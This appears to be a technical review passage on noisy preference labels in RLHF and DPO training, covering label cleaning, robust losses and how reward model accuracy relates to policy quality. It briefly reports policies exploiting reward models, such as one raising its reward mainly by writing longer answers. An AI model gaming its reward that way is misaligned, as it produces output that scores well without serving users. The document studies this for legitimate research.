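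The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are random, and the people who checked the reversals worked with the same team as the people who built the filter. If both groups tend to favor detailed answers, for example, the 92% figure partly measures how well the filter learned that tendency.

### Dropping the close pairs

A simpler cleaning method drops pairs whose responses are too similar in quality, whatever the label. Gao and colleagues tested this in the DPO experiments that measured how label flips affect the win rate. They calculated each pair's confidence by applying σ to the difference between its gold scores, and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 keeps pairs whose scores differ by more than log 4, or about 1.39.

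This threshold removed over half the pairs but still raised the win rate at every noise rate when the noise came from Bradley-Terry sampling or from errors in the gold scores. Under these types of noise, the filter discards the pairs most likely to be mislabeled. With sampling noise at 20% overall on summaries, a pair with a score difference of 1.39 has an 18% chance of a wrong label, and a pair with a difference of 3 has a 3% chance.

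Filtering didn't help against uniform flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Very strict thresholds, such as 0.99, lowered the win rate for every type of noise because they left too little data.

These results are an upper limit on what a developer could expect, because the confidence came from the same gold model that defined the correct labels. A developer would have to use an imperfect reward model, which may share the annotators' biases.

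### Label smoothing and the debiased loss

Gao and colleagues tried ordinary regularization, the simplest remedy to apply during training. A stronger KL penalty generally did not help, and a higher dropout rate, which switches off more of the network at random during training, significantly lowered the win rate.

Label smoothing takes the possibility of a wrong label into account. Write m for the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses, p = σ(m) for the probability the model gives to the recorded label, and e for the assumed flip rate. The ordinary loss is −log σ(m). If the label is wrong with probability e, a natural step is to average the loss over both possibilities:

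smoothed loss = −(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m).

In DPO, this version is called cDPO. For a single label, the loss is lowest at p = 1 − e, so with e = 20%, raising the model's confidence in that label above 80% increases the loss.

Smoothing prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the flips. If a response wins a share q of the recorded labels, the loss with smoothing e fits the probability e + (1 − 2e)q. Flipping a share e of the labels changes q in the same way. A 90:10 preference becomes 74:26 after 20% of the labels flip, and smoothing with e = 0.2 then shrinks it to 64:36.

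The debiased loss, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced as robust DPO (rDPO), corrects for the flips instead. The aim is a loss whose average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), and look for a combination aℓ(m) + bℓ(−m). A true label survives with probability 1 − e and flips with probability e, which swaps the two terms. The average is therefore

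[(1 − e)a + eb] ℓ(m) + [(1 − e)b + ea] ℓ(−m).

For this to equal ℓ(m), the first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) and b = −e/(1 − 2e), so

debiased loss = [(1 − e) ℓ(m) − e ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2e).

Xu and colleagues compare such losses by their gradient weight, which sets how strongly a pair changes the model. This weight is 1 − p for the ordinary loss, 1 − p − e for the smoothed loss, and 1 − p + e/(1 − 2e) for the debiased loss. Their own method, FA-DPO, incorporates a two-stage model of flips into the loss, −log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]. Its weight is the ordinary weight multiplied by (1 − 2e)p / [(1 − 2e)p + e].

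The reward difference between the two summaries of the beach-date post is again 0.8 in favour of A, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. In this example, A really is better and the flip rate is 20%, so 80% of such labels favour A. The last column gives the average push, with pushes towards B counted as negative.

| Loss, with e = 20% | Push if the label favours A | Push if the label favours B | Average push towards A |
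|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Smoothed | 0.11 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Debiased | 0.64 | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| FA-DPO | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

With clean labels, the ordinary loss would push towards A by 0.31. The debiased loss gives exactly the same push on average. The smoothed loss no longer pushes towards A, because the model's 69% is already slightly above that loss's target of 68%.

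The debiased loss has two weaknesses. Its weight never falls below e/(1 − 2e), here 0.33, so the model can keep lowering the loss on a pair by increasing the margin without limit. Large models can also memorize individual labels, including wrong ones, and doing so lowers this loss.

The loss also requires the right flip rate. Suppose 90% of people prefer A and no labels are flipped. A developer who assumes a 20% flip rate would expect no response to win more than 80% of labels. Because A wins 90%, the loss has no finite optimum, and training can push the model to extremes even though the labels reflect real disagreement between careful annotators.

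These weaknesses may explain why the debiased loss did badly in PrefCleanBench. Without cleaning, its policies scored lower than those from plain DPO on every dataset, including 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF and 5.81 against 6.51 on HelpSteer2. Majority-vote removal improved the debiased policies on all four datasets, but on HH-RLHF they still scored below policies trained with plain DPO on the original labels. This is only one test of the method, and the training settings may have suited plain DPO better.

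FA-DPO avoids the endless push because its weight shrinks to zero as the model becomes confident. It also discounts labels that strongly contradict the model. If the model gives the recorded label a 5% chance, the ordinary weight is 0.95 and the FA-DPO weight is 0.12. This protects against flipped labels once the model is mostly right, but if the model is wrong, it would also discount the labels that could correct it. When its estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds 50%, FA-DPO trains the model towards the opposite label.

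### Deciding pair by pair during training

Wang and colleagues used their score gap to set a separate target for each pair, σ(gap). For the pair about studying for a test, with a gap of −5.86, the target is 0.3%, which amounts to reversing the label. For a pair with a gap near zero, the target is about 50%, so the model learns to score both responses alike. On summaries, policies trained this way won 64 comparisons and lost 28, a better result than reversal alone. A version that only required wider margins on clear pairs, without correcting any labels, did equally well on summaries (65 to 25). But on harmful prompts, the margin version won only 22 comparisons, while the version with individual targets won 69.

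*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) makes a similar decision during policy training, treating each label as possibly correct, reversed or a tie. After a warm-up with plain DPO, the method compares each pair's DPO margin with the running average. A margin well above average is evidence that the label is correct, one well below average is evidence that it is reversed, and one close to average is evidence of a tie. The loss is a weighted mixture of the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a term that pulls the margin towards zero.

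They compared the method with earlier noise-robust losses on the original UltraFeedback data, without flipping any labels. The table averages their results over three base models and seven sets of test prompts. Each win rate is measured against a policy trained with plain DPO on the same data, so 50% means no benefit.

| Loss | Average win rate | Comparisons below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 46.1% | 18 of 21 |
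| RE-PO | 49.5% | 10 of 21 |
| Dr.DPO | 49.8% | 11 of 21 |
| ROPO | 56.9% | 5 of 21 |
| PLC-DPO | 59.0% | 2 of 21 |

On fairly clean data, label smoothing lowered the win rate by about four points, and RE-PO and Dr.DPO made no difference on average. RE-PO and Dr.DPO weight each pair by how reliable its label seems, as does the reliability-weighted DPO of Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu. Their theory helps explain why this weighting helped so little, since it is rarely possible to tell from a single label whether it was flipped. ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, combines a robust loss with filtering. It did well on UltraFeedback but not elsewhere. In a wider test on four datasets, its win rate averaged 46.7% and was 12.7% at worst, while PLC-DPO averaged 60.5% and was 41.2% at worst.

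To test noise tolerance, Cho and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared each policy with a plain DPO policy trained on the unflipped labels, using 80 test prompts. With 30% flipped, PLC-DPO won 62% of comparisons and ROPO 57%, while RE-PO won 39% and Dr.DPO 34%. With so few prompts, a result can easily be off by ten points, but the gap between the two pairs of methods is larger than that. The results table doesn't include plain DPO trained on the flipped labels, so we can't tell from it how much each method recovered.

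Reversal seems to matter here. In a test of the method's parts, the full version averaged 59.0% across four sets of prompts, compared with 51.6% for a version without reversal and 53.4% for one that only gave doubtful pairs less weight.

However, PLC-DPO puts far too much weight on reversing labels. With 5% of labels flipped, it assigned 27% of its total weight to the reverse of the given label, and with 30% flipped it assigned 47%. UltraFeedback has some wrong labels of its own, but probably too few to explain the excess. Because the method compares each margin with the average, it would treat some pairs as suspect even in a dataset with no wrong labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from reducing overconfidence in general rather than from finding wrong labels. On the smallest model, PLC-DPO lost to plain DPO on two of the seven sets of prompts, with win rates of 42.5% and 45.8%.

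### When similar models clean and grade

Most of this evidence comes from policies graded by a reward model or language model. If the models that clean the labels share a bias with the grader, such as a bias toward polished answers, part of the measured gain will reflect that bias.

PrefCleanBench is exposed to this risk because its six voting models came from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, where Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or learned from very similar data. The PrefCleanBench researchers repeated the grading with two other reward models, one from the same family as a voting model. Majority-vote removal raised the score in seven of eight cases. The exception was on UltraFeedback, where one of these two graders scored the policy trained on uncleaned data above the policies from all 13 cleaning methods.

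GPT-4o's judgements are a useful check because it was not part of the vote, but the benchmark counts ties as successes, so a policy no better than the original would score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored between 58% and 69%, although ten of them had lowered the average reward. One cleaning method also used GPT-4o to identify suspect pairs, but GPT-4o's evaluations did not favour that method. After it removed the suspect pairs from HH-RLHF, the resulting policy won or tied only 49% of the time.

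The main results for PLC-DPO also use a reward model as the judge, one of the Skywork series. Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejudge some of the comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter model. PLC-DPO's win rate over plain DPO fell from 77% to 61% on one set of prompts and from 61% to 57% on another. ROPO's fell from 72% to 55% and from 59% to 57%. Both methods still beat plain DPO, but on the first set each lost more than half of its margin above 50%.

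## Studies that relate reward model accuracy to policy quality

A developer who cleans preference labels usually first sees reward model accuracy rise by a few points. If scores and errors are well behaved, a short calculation shows how much that gain should improve the results of best-of-n sampling. Experiments with trained policies often differ from this prediction, especially under reinforcement learning.

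### What a point of accuracy should be worth

Suppose that the gold and proxy scores of a policy's responses to a prompt are jointly normal with correlation r, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response with a proxy score of s then has an expected gold score of r × s. The highest proxy score among 16 responses averages 1.77, so best-of-16 sampling raises the expected gold score by 1.77r. This is a fraction r of the gain from a perfect reward model, and the fraction is the same for any number of sampled responses.

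The correlation also determines accuracy. For two responses, the difference in gold score and the difference in proxy score have the same correlation r, and the proxy ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. One can picture each pair of responses as a random direction in a plane. The gold difference is positive on one side of a line through the origin, the proxy difference is positive on one side of another line, and the angle between the lines is arccos(r). The signs disagree for a share arccos(r)/π of all directions, so

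accuracy = 1 − arccos(r)/π = ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

Turned around, r = sin[π(accuracy − ½)].

| Accuracy | Share of possible gain (r) | Gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 0.55 |
| 65% | 45% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 59% | 1.04 |
| 75% | 71% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 81% | 1.43 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.68 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.77 |

Near 70% accuracy, each additional point of accuracy adds about 2.5 percentage points of the possible gain. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% adds less than four percentage points in total.

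The same share applies to an ideal policy trained with a KL penalty. If the scores are normally distributed, optimization that raises the average proxy score by t raises the average gold score by r × t, and the KL divergence depends only on t.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula uses accuracy against correct labels. If 16% of the test labels are wrong at random, a measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 79%, so the share of the gain is 80% instead of 59%.

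The test pairs must also come from the policy itself. Many benchmarks pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and these pairs are easier to judge than two answers from the same model.

At the same average accuracy, a reward model yields a smaller gain when its accuracy varies across prompts. A model that is 90% accurate on half the prompts and 60% accurate on the other half averages 75% and yields 63% of the possible gain, while a model that is 75% accurate on every prompt yields 71%.

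Finally, the calculation leaves out overoptimization, because it assumes that proxy and gold scores are related in the same way at the very top of the range as in the middle.

### Ten reward models, each taken as the truth

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested the link between reward model accuracy and policy quality by flipping preference labels. They combined eight public preference datasets into about 112,000 pairs and trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different share of the labels flipped. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations from only ten models.

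They optimized a policy against every reward model, using best-of-1,280 sampling and PPO without a KL penalty. To compare the results, they computed what they call the normalized drop ratio:

ratio = (gold score after optimizing the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimizing the gold model − starting gold score).

Suppose the starting policy has a gold score of 1, optimizing the gold model directly raises it to 3, and optimizing the proxy raises it to 2.2. The ratio is the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved, which here is (2.2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.6, so a higher ratio is better despite the name. In the normal model, the ratio for best-of-n sampling is exactly r, so accuracy would determine it completely.

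In the experiment, reward model accuracy only partly determined policy quality. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the ratio, which compares their rankings, was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. With both methods, reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

Wen and colleagues make predictions from the same normal model. They solve it numerically and plot a slightly different quantity, the gold score gained per unit of proxy score, which equals r². Several of their best-of-n results lie far from the predicted curve. As n increased, the gold score hardly fell when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped. So a modest change in the gold model can determine whether a reward model appears prone to overoptimization.

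The design limits what the results can show about label quality. All ten reward models share a base model and most of their labels, so they probably share many errors that comparing them can't reveal. In most combinations, the gold model was also trained on flipped labels. A proxy trained on cleaner labels than its gold model is then counted as inaccurate wherever the two disagree, even if the proxy is right.

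### Which test pairs predict the policy best

Wen and colleagues also tried to make accuracy a better predictor of policy quality by measuring it on responses from the policy being trained, but this didn't consistently help. For best-of-n sampling, the correlation was 0.64 with the policy's own responses and 0.75 with the original benchmark responses. For PPO, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61, respectively.

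The quality of the responses mattered more. Reward model accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when measured on pairs of a middling and a poor response, and PPO results when measured on pairs of a very good and a middling one. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, until most of its responses are good and the reward model has to rank good responses against each other.

Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the researchers held the number of comparisons constant and added realistic annotation noise, the extra responses still helped for best-of-n sampling but did not clearly help for PPO.

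Expected calibration error had almost no relation to policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. The better calibration that Shen and colleagues saw after flipping labels is therefore unlikely to mean a better policy.

The correlation for PPO was 0.48 without a KL penalty and 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05, which suggests that a moderate penalty makes PPO more predictable. However, the main experiment also used no penalty and gave 0.61. Since two measurements of the same setting differed by 0.13, much of the apparent improvement could be chance.

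### When moderate accuracy looked best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that reward models of intermediate accuracy produced the best policies, whether the reward model scored relevance, factuality or completeness. They trained three sizes of Google's T5 model to answer ambiguous factual questions, and varied accuracy by saving each reward model at many points during its training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness.

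The evidence is too weak to support a general rule. The researchers scored the policies with three other reward models whose accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%, about the same as those of the best reward models under test. Reward models with these accuracies can't reliably rank policies that differ only slightly. Picking the best policy also favours reward models in the middle of the accuracy range. If accuracy stops mattering above some level, the best of many policies will usually come from a reward model other than the most accurate one.

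Early and late checkpoints also differ in ways other than accuracy. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate reward model, and that variability could have helped training regardless of accuracy. Stopping training early is different from adding wrong labels, so the result is not a reason to leave errors in a dataset.

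Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of small policies and one reward model architecture. The dataset has fewer than 4,000 training questions, and the largest T5 model they used has 770 million parameters. Wen and colleagues used a larger policy and a broader set of prompts, and found that higher reward model accuracy generally went with better policies.

### Accurate rankings with small score differences

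*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an accurate reward model can give poor results in reinforcement learning because accuracy depends only on the order of the model's scores, while policy training also depends on the distances between them.

Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and one is better. Reward model X scores the better one 0.9 and the other 0.1, while Y scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both models rank the pair correctly. Policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO raise a response's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above the policy's average reward. That difference is 0.4 under X and 0.01 under Y, so the policy initially improves 40 times more slowly under Y.

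The paper calls the spread of scores over a policy's likely responses the reward variance. It proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the proxy reward, because a policy that barely changes can't improve much on either.

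A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the policy arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to one good response and ranks nearly all the others wrongly. The proof assumes that each response has its own adjustable parameter, which is far simpler than a language model. The theorem also concerns only speed, so an inaccurate reward model can produce a better policy over a short training run and still lead to a worse one in the end.

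None of this affects best-of-n sampling, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### An experiment without label errors

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold model, so all the training labels were correct by construction. They trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying the share of training prompts whose response pairs came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth was the gold model with its score differences compressed, so it ranked every pair correctly but had low variance. They put all the scores on a common scale before training the policies.

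| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

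Training against the compressed gold model raised the gold score much more slowly than training against less accurate reward models. For roughly the first two passes through the prompts, one of the trained proxies did better than the gold model. With longer training, the gold score under the proxies levelled off sooner and could fall.

After one pass, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the compressed one, built to separate accuracy from variance, has a large influence on them. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters.

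The last two columns may be more useful to someone buying labels. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs had the highest accuracy of the five on UltraFeedback and the lowest on the policy's own responses. Under the normal model, 76.2% accuracy would keep 73% of the possible gain from best-of-n sampling, but 58.7% would keep only 27%. Reward models with this pattern gave poor results and tended to cause overoptimization. No label was wrong, so cleaning would have changed nothing, but new comparisons of the policy's own responses raised accuracy on those responses.

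The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, and the one that led to the most improvement varied by policy. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in proxy reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate, so the gold score didn't rise accordingly.

### Ranking errors that do little harm

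A follow-up paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), examines which errors matter in reinforcement learning. If a reward model ranks two poor responses in the wrong order but scores both below the policy's average, training makes both less likely, so the error does little harm. Errors on responses that the policy almost never gives also have little effect at first.

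Some reward model errors can help policy training. In one simulation, the best response has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre response, training first increases that response's probability and then stalls, because the policy rarely produces any other response to compare it with. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy moves directly toward the best one.

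The researchers trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models and used ArmoRM as the gold standard. The correlation between reward model accuracy and the increase in gold score was below 0.4 and in some cases negative. They then stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error when the reward model scored the worse response below the policy's average. This usually improved the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

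The theory suggests that label cleaning should prioritize errors that lead the reward model to score a bad and fairly common response above the policy's average, although Shang and colleagues did not test this. Wrong labels on pairs of poor responses should matter less, provided the reward model still learns from other pairs that both responses are poor.

### One benchmark, two kinds of optimization

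In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-n sampling with PPO on a larger scale. In most of the benchmark's tasks, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

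For PPO, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3, against 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Same, with some labels flipped | 3 | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 |
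| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

In the first row, reward models that differ by 19 points on the benchmark produce policies that score within 1.2 points of one another. The correlation between reward model score and policy score is about −0.3, but adding the three models from the second row raises it to about 0.9. The correlation depends heavily on how bad the worst reward models are, so correlations from studies that cover different ranges of reward model quality are not comparable.

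The cause of the plateau is not established, but the KL penalty is one possibility. In the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, a tight limit on divergence caps the gain regardless of how many comparisons the reward model was trained on.

Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on flipped labels, but they don't give the share of labels they flipped. One of these models has the same base model, dataset, learning rate and number of training passes as a model trained without flipped labels, which allows a rare direct comparison.

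| Measure | Original labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 55.6 | 42.0 |
| Accuracy on votes by Chatbot Arena users | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| Best-of-16 | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| Policy after PPO | 60.7 | 56.4 |

PPO raised the policy's score by 6.6 points with the original labels and by 2.3 with the flipped ones, about a third as much. With best-of-16 sampling, the flipped labels preserved about 85% of the gain over a rough baseline of 39.7. That baseline is the best-of-16 result for the reward model that scored 21.9 on the benchmark, which chose almost at random. Accuracy on user votes hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage. This is only one pair of reward models, but the result agrees with the larger losses that Zhang and colleagues saw under PPO.

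The last row of the larger table shows that a mismatch between the reward model's base and the policy's can harm the policy as much as flipped labels. The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling. Under PPO, however, they produced policies barely better than the starting one and no better than the policy trained with the flipped-label reward model in the comparison above. The effect remained with a weaker KL penalty. Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 come from the same original model but had different later training. The researchers advise developers to apply a top-ranked reward model's recipe to their own policy's model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

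### Votes from real users

Most of these studies judge policies with another reward model or with standard tests. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead. They had nine highly rated reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scoring response became the preferred one in a pair, and a response of random rank became the rejected one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with DPO on each reward model's pairs and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes.

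The best policy scored 1,216, the starting policy 1,178 and the worst 1,172. On the site's scale, the best policy's 38-point lead over the starting policy means it would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest (340 billion parameters), produced policies that scored slightly below the starting policy, though those differences are within the margin of error.

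Accuracy on a separate set of Arena votes predicted the policies' scores better than any other measure tested, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the scores. The Arena correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used each reward model's accuracy on its weakest type of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Another reason, under the normal model, is that uneven accuracy produces a smaller gain than even accuracy with the same average.

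Accuracy may predict policy quality better here than in the PPO studies because DPO only uses the reward model to rank responses, so the distances between its scores have no effect. The set of votes also came from the same website as the final judgements, which gave it an advantage over other benchmarks. The highest correlations are partly the result of selection, because there were only nine policies and dozens of combinations of measure and prompt type. Frick and colleagues caution that a reward model might need different qualities for PPO.

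### Better preference data or a better reward model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the main choices in preference training, starting from a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 policy that averaged 56.8 on 11 tests. They concluded that preference data matter most, followed by the algorithm and then the reward model. Training the policy with DPO on each of 14 datasets gave averages between 51.5 and 61.0.

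| Preference data | Pairs | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of scores for separate aspects | 60,908 | 61.0 |

HelpSteer matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many pairs. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the full range of 9.5 points doesn't measure the effect of label quality alone. Much of the poor result for the Arena votes came from safety tests, where the score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Arena users may prefer answers that those tests penalize, so the low score may reflect different preferences rather than careless labeling.

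The two UltraFeedback rows come closest to isolating the effect of the labels. Both use the same prompts and responses, but one uses GPT-4's overall score and the other averages its scores for separate aspects, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Averaging added only 0.7 points, though neither set of labels was especially bad.

The researchers then improved the reward model and trained policies with PPO on the same prompts.

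| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

More varied data raised the smaller reward model's benchmark score by 19 points, but the policy became slightly worse. The larger UltraFeedback model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 sampling but added only 0.6 points after PPO, mostly from mathematics. By comparison, the Skywork policies gained between 0.3 and 1.5 points for each point of reward model score. Averaging over 11 tests may also hide improvements, because several of the tests measure factual knowledge or coding, which preference training changed little.

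Reward model size mattered more in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), where the largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, produced the policy with the best style-adjusted score on Arena Hard. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. A higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy there either.

Reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of very different quality. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two language models acting as judges, which had 14 and 32 billion parameters and comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with the smaller judge kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with the larger judge collapsed.

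### Whether label noise slows training

Randomly flipped labels shrink the differences between a reward model's scores even where they don't change the ranking. Combined with the theory of Razin and colleagues, this suggests that noisy labels could slow policy training even when the reward model's accuracy stays the same. This is an inference from two separate results.

As a rough estimate, flipping 30% of labels reduces the score difference to 37% of its original value for a pair on which people are divided 75 to 25. If every difference shrank by that factor, the reward variance would fall to 0.37² = 14% of its original value, and the lower bound on training time would rise by a factor of 0.14^(−1/3), or about 1.9. The actual slowdown could be larger because this is only a lower bound.

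Many training pipelines would cancel much of this effect by rescaling rewards. GRPO usually divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, and Razin and colleagues also put their reward models on a common scale, so multiplying every score by a constant makes no difference. But rescaling would not correct for clear and close preferences shrinking by different amounts, and it could enlarge any errors from memorized labels.

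High variance in a reward model's scores also doesn't guarantee that they are useful, because errors contribute to the variance as well as true differences. In the PPO test by Zhang and colleagues, the policy trained on the noisy proxy moved further from its starting point, so its training doesn't appear to have slowed down. The results from the flipped reward models of Malik and colleagues are also inconclusive, because the reward models' benchmark scores fell along with the policy's.

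To isolate the effect, a researcher would need two reward models, one trained with flipped labels and one without, that are equally accurate on the policy's own responses. This should be possible if the dataset with flipped labels is large enough. The researcher could then train policies against each model, with and without rescaled rewards, to see whether the gold score rises more slowly under the model trained with flipped labels and whether rescaling removes the delay.
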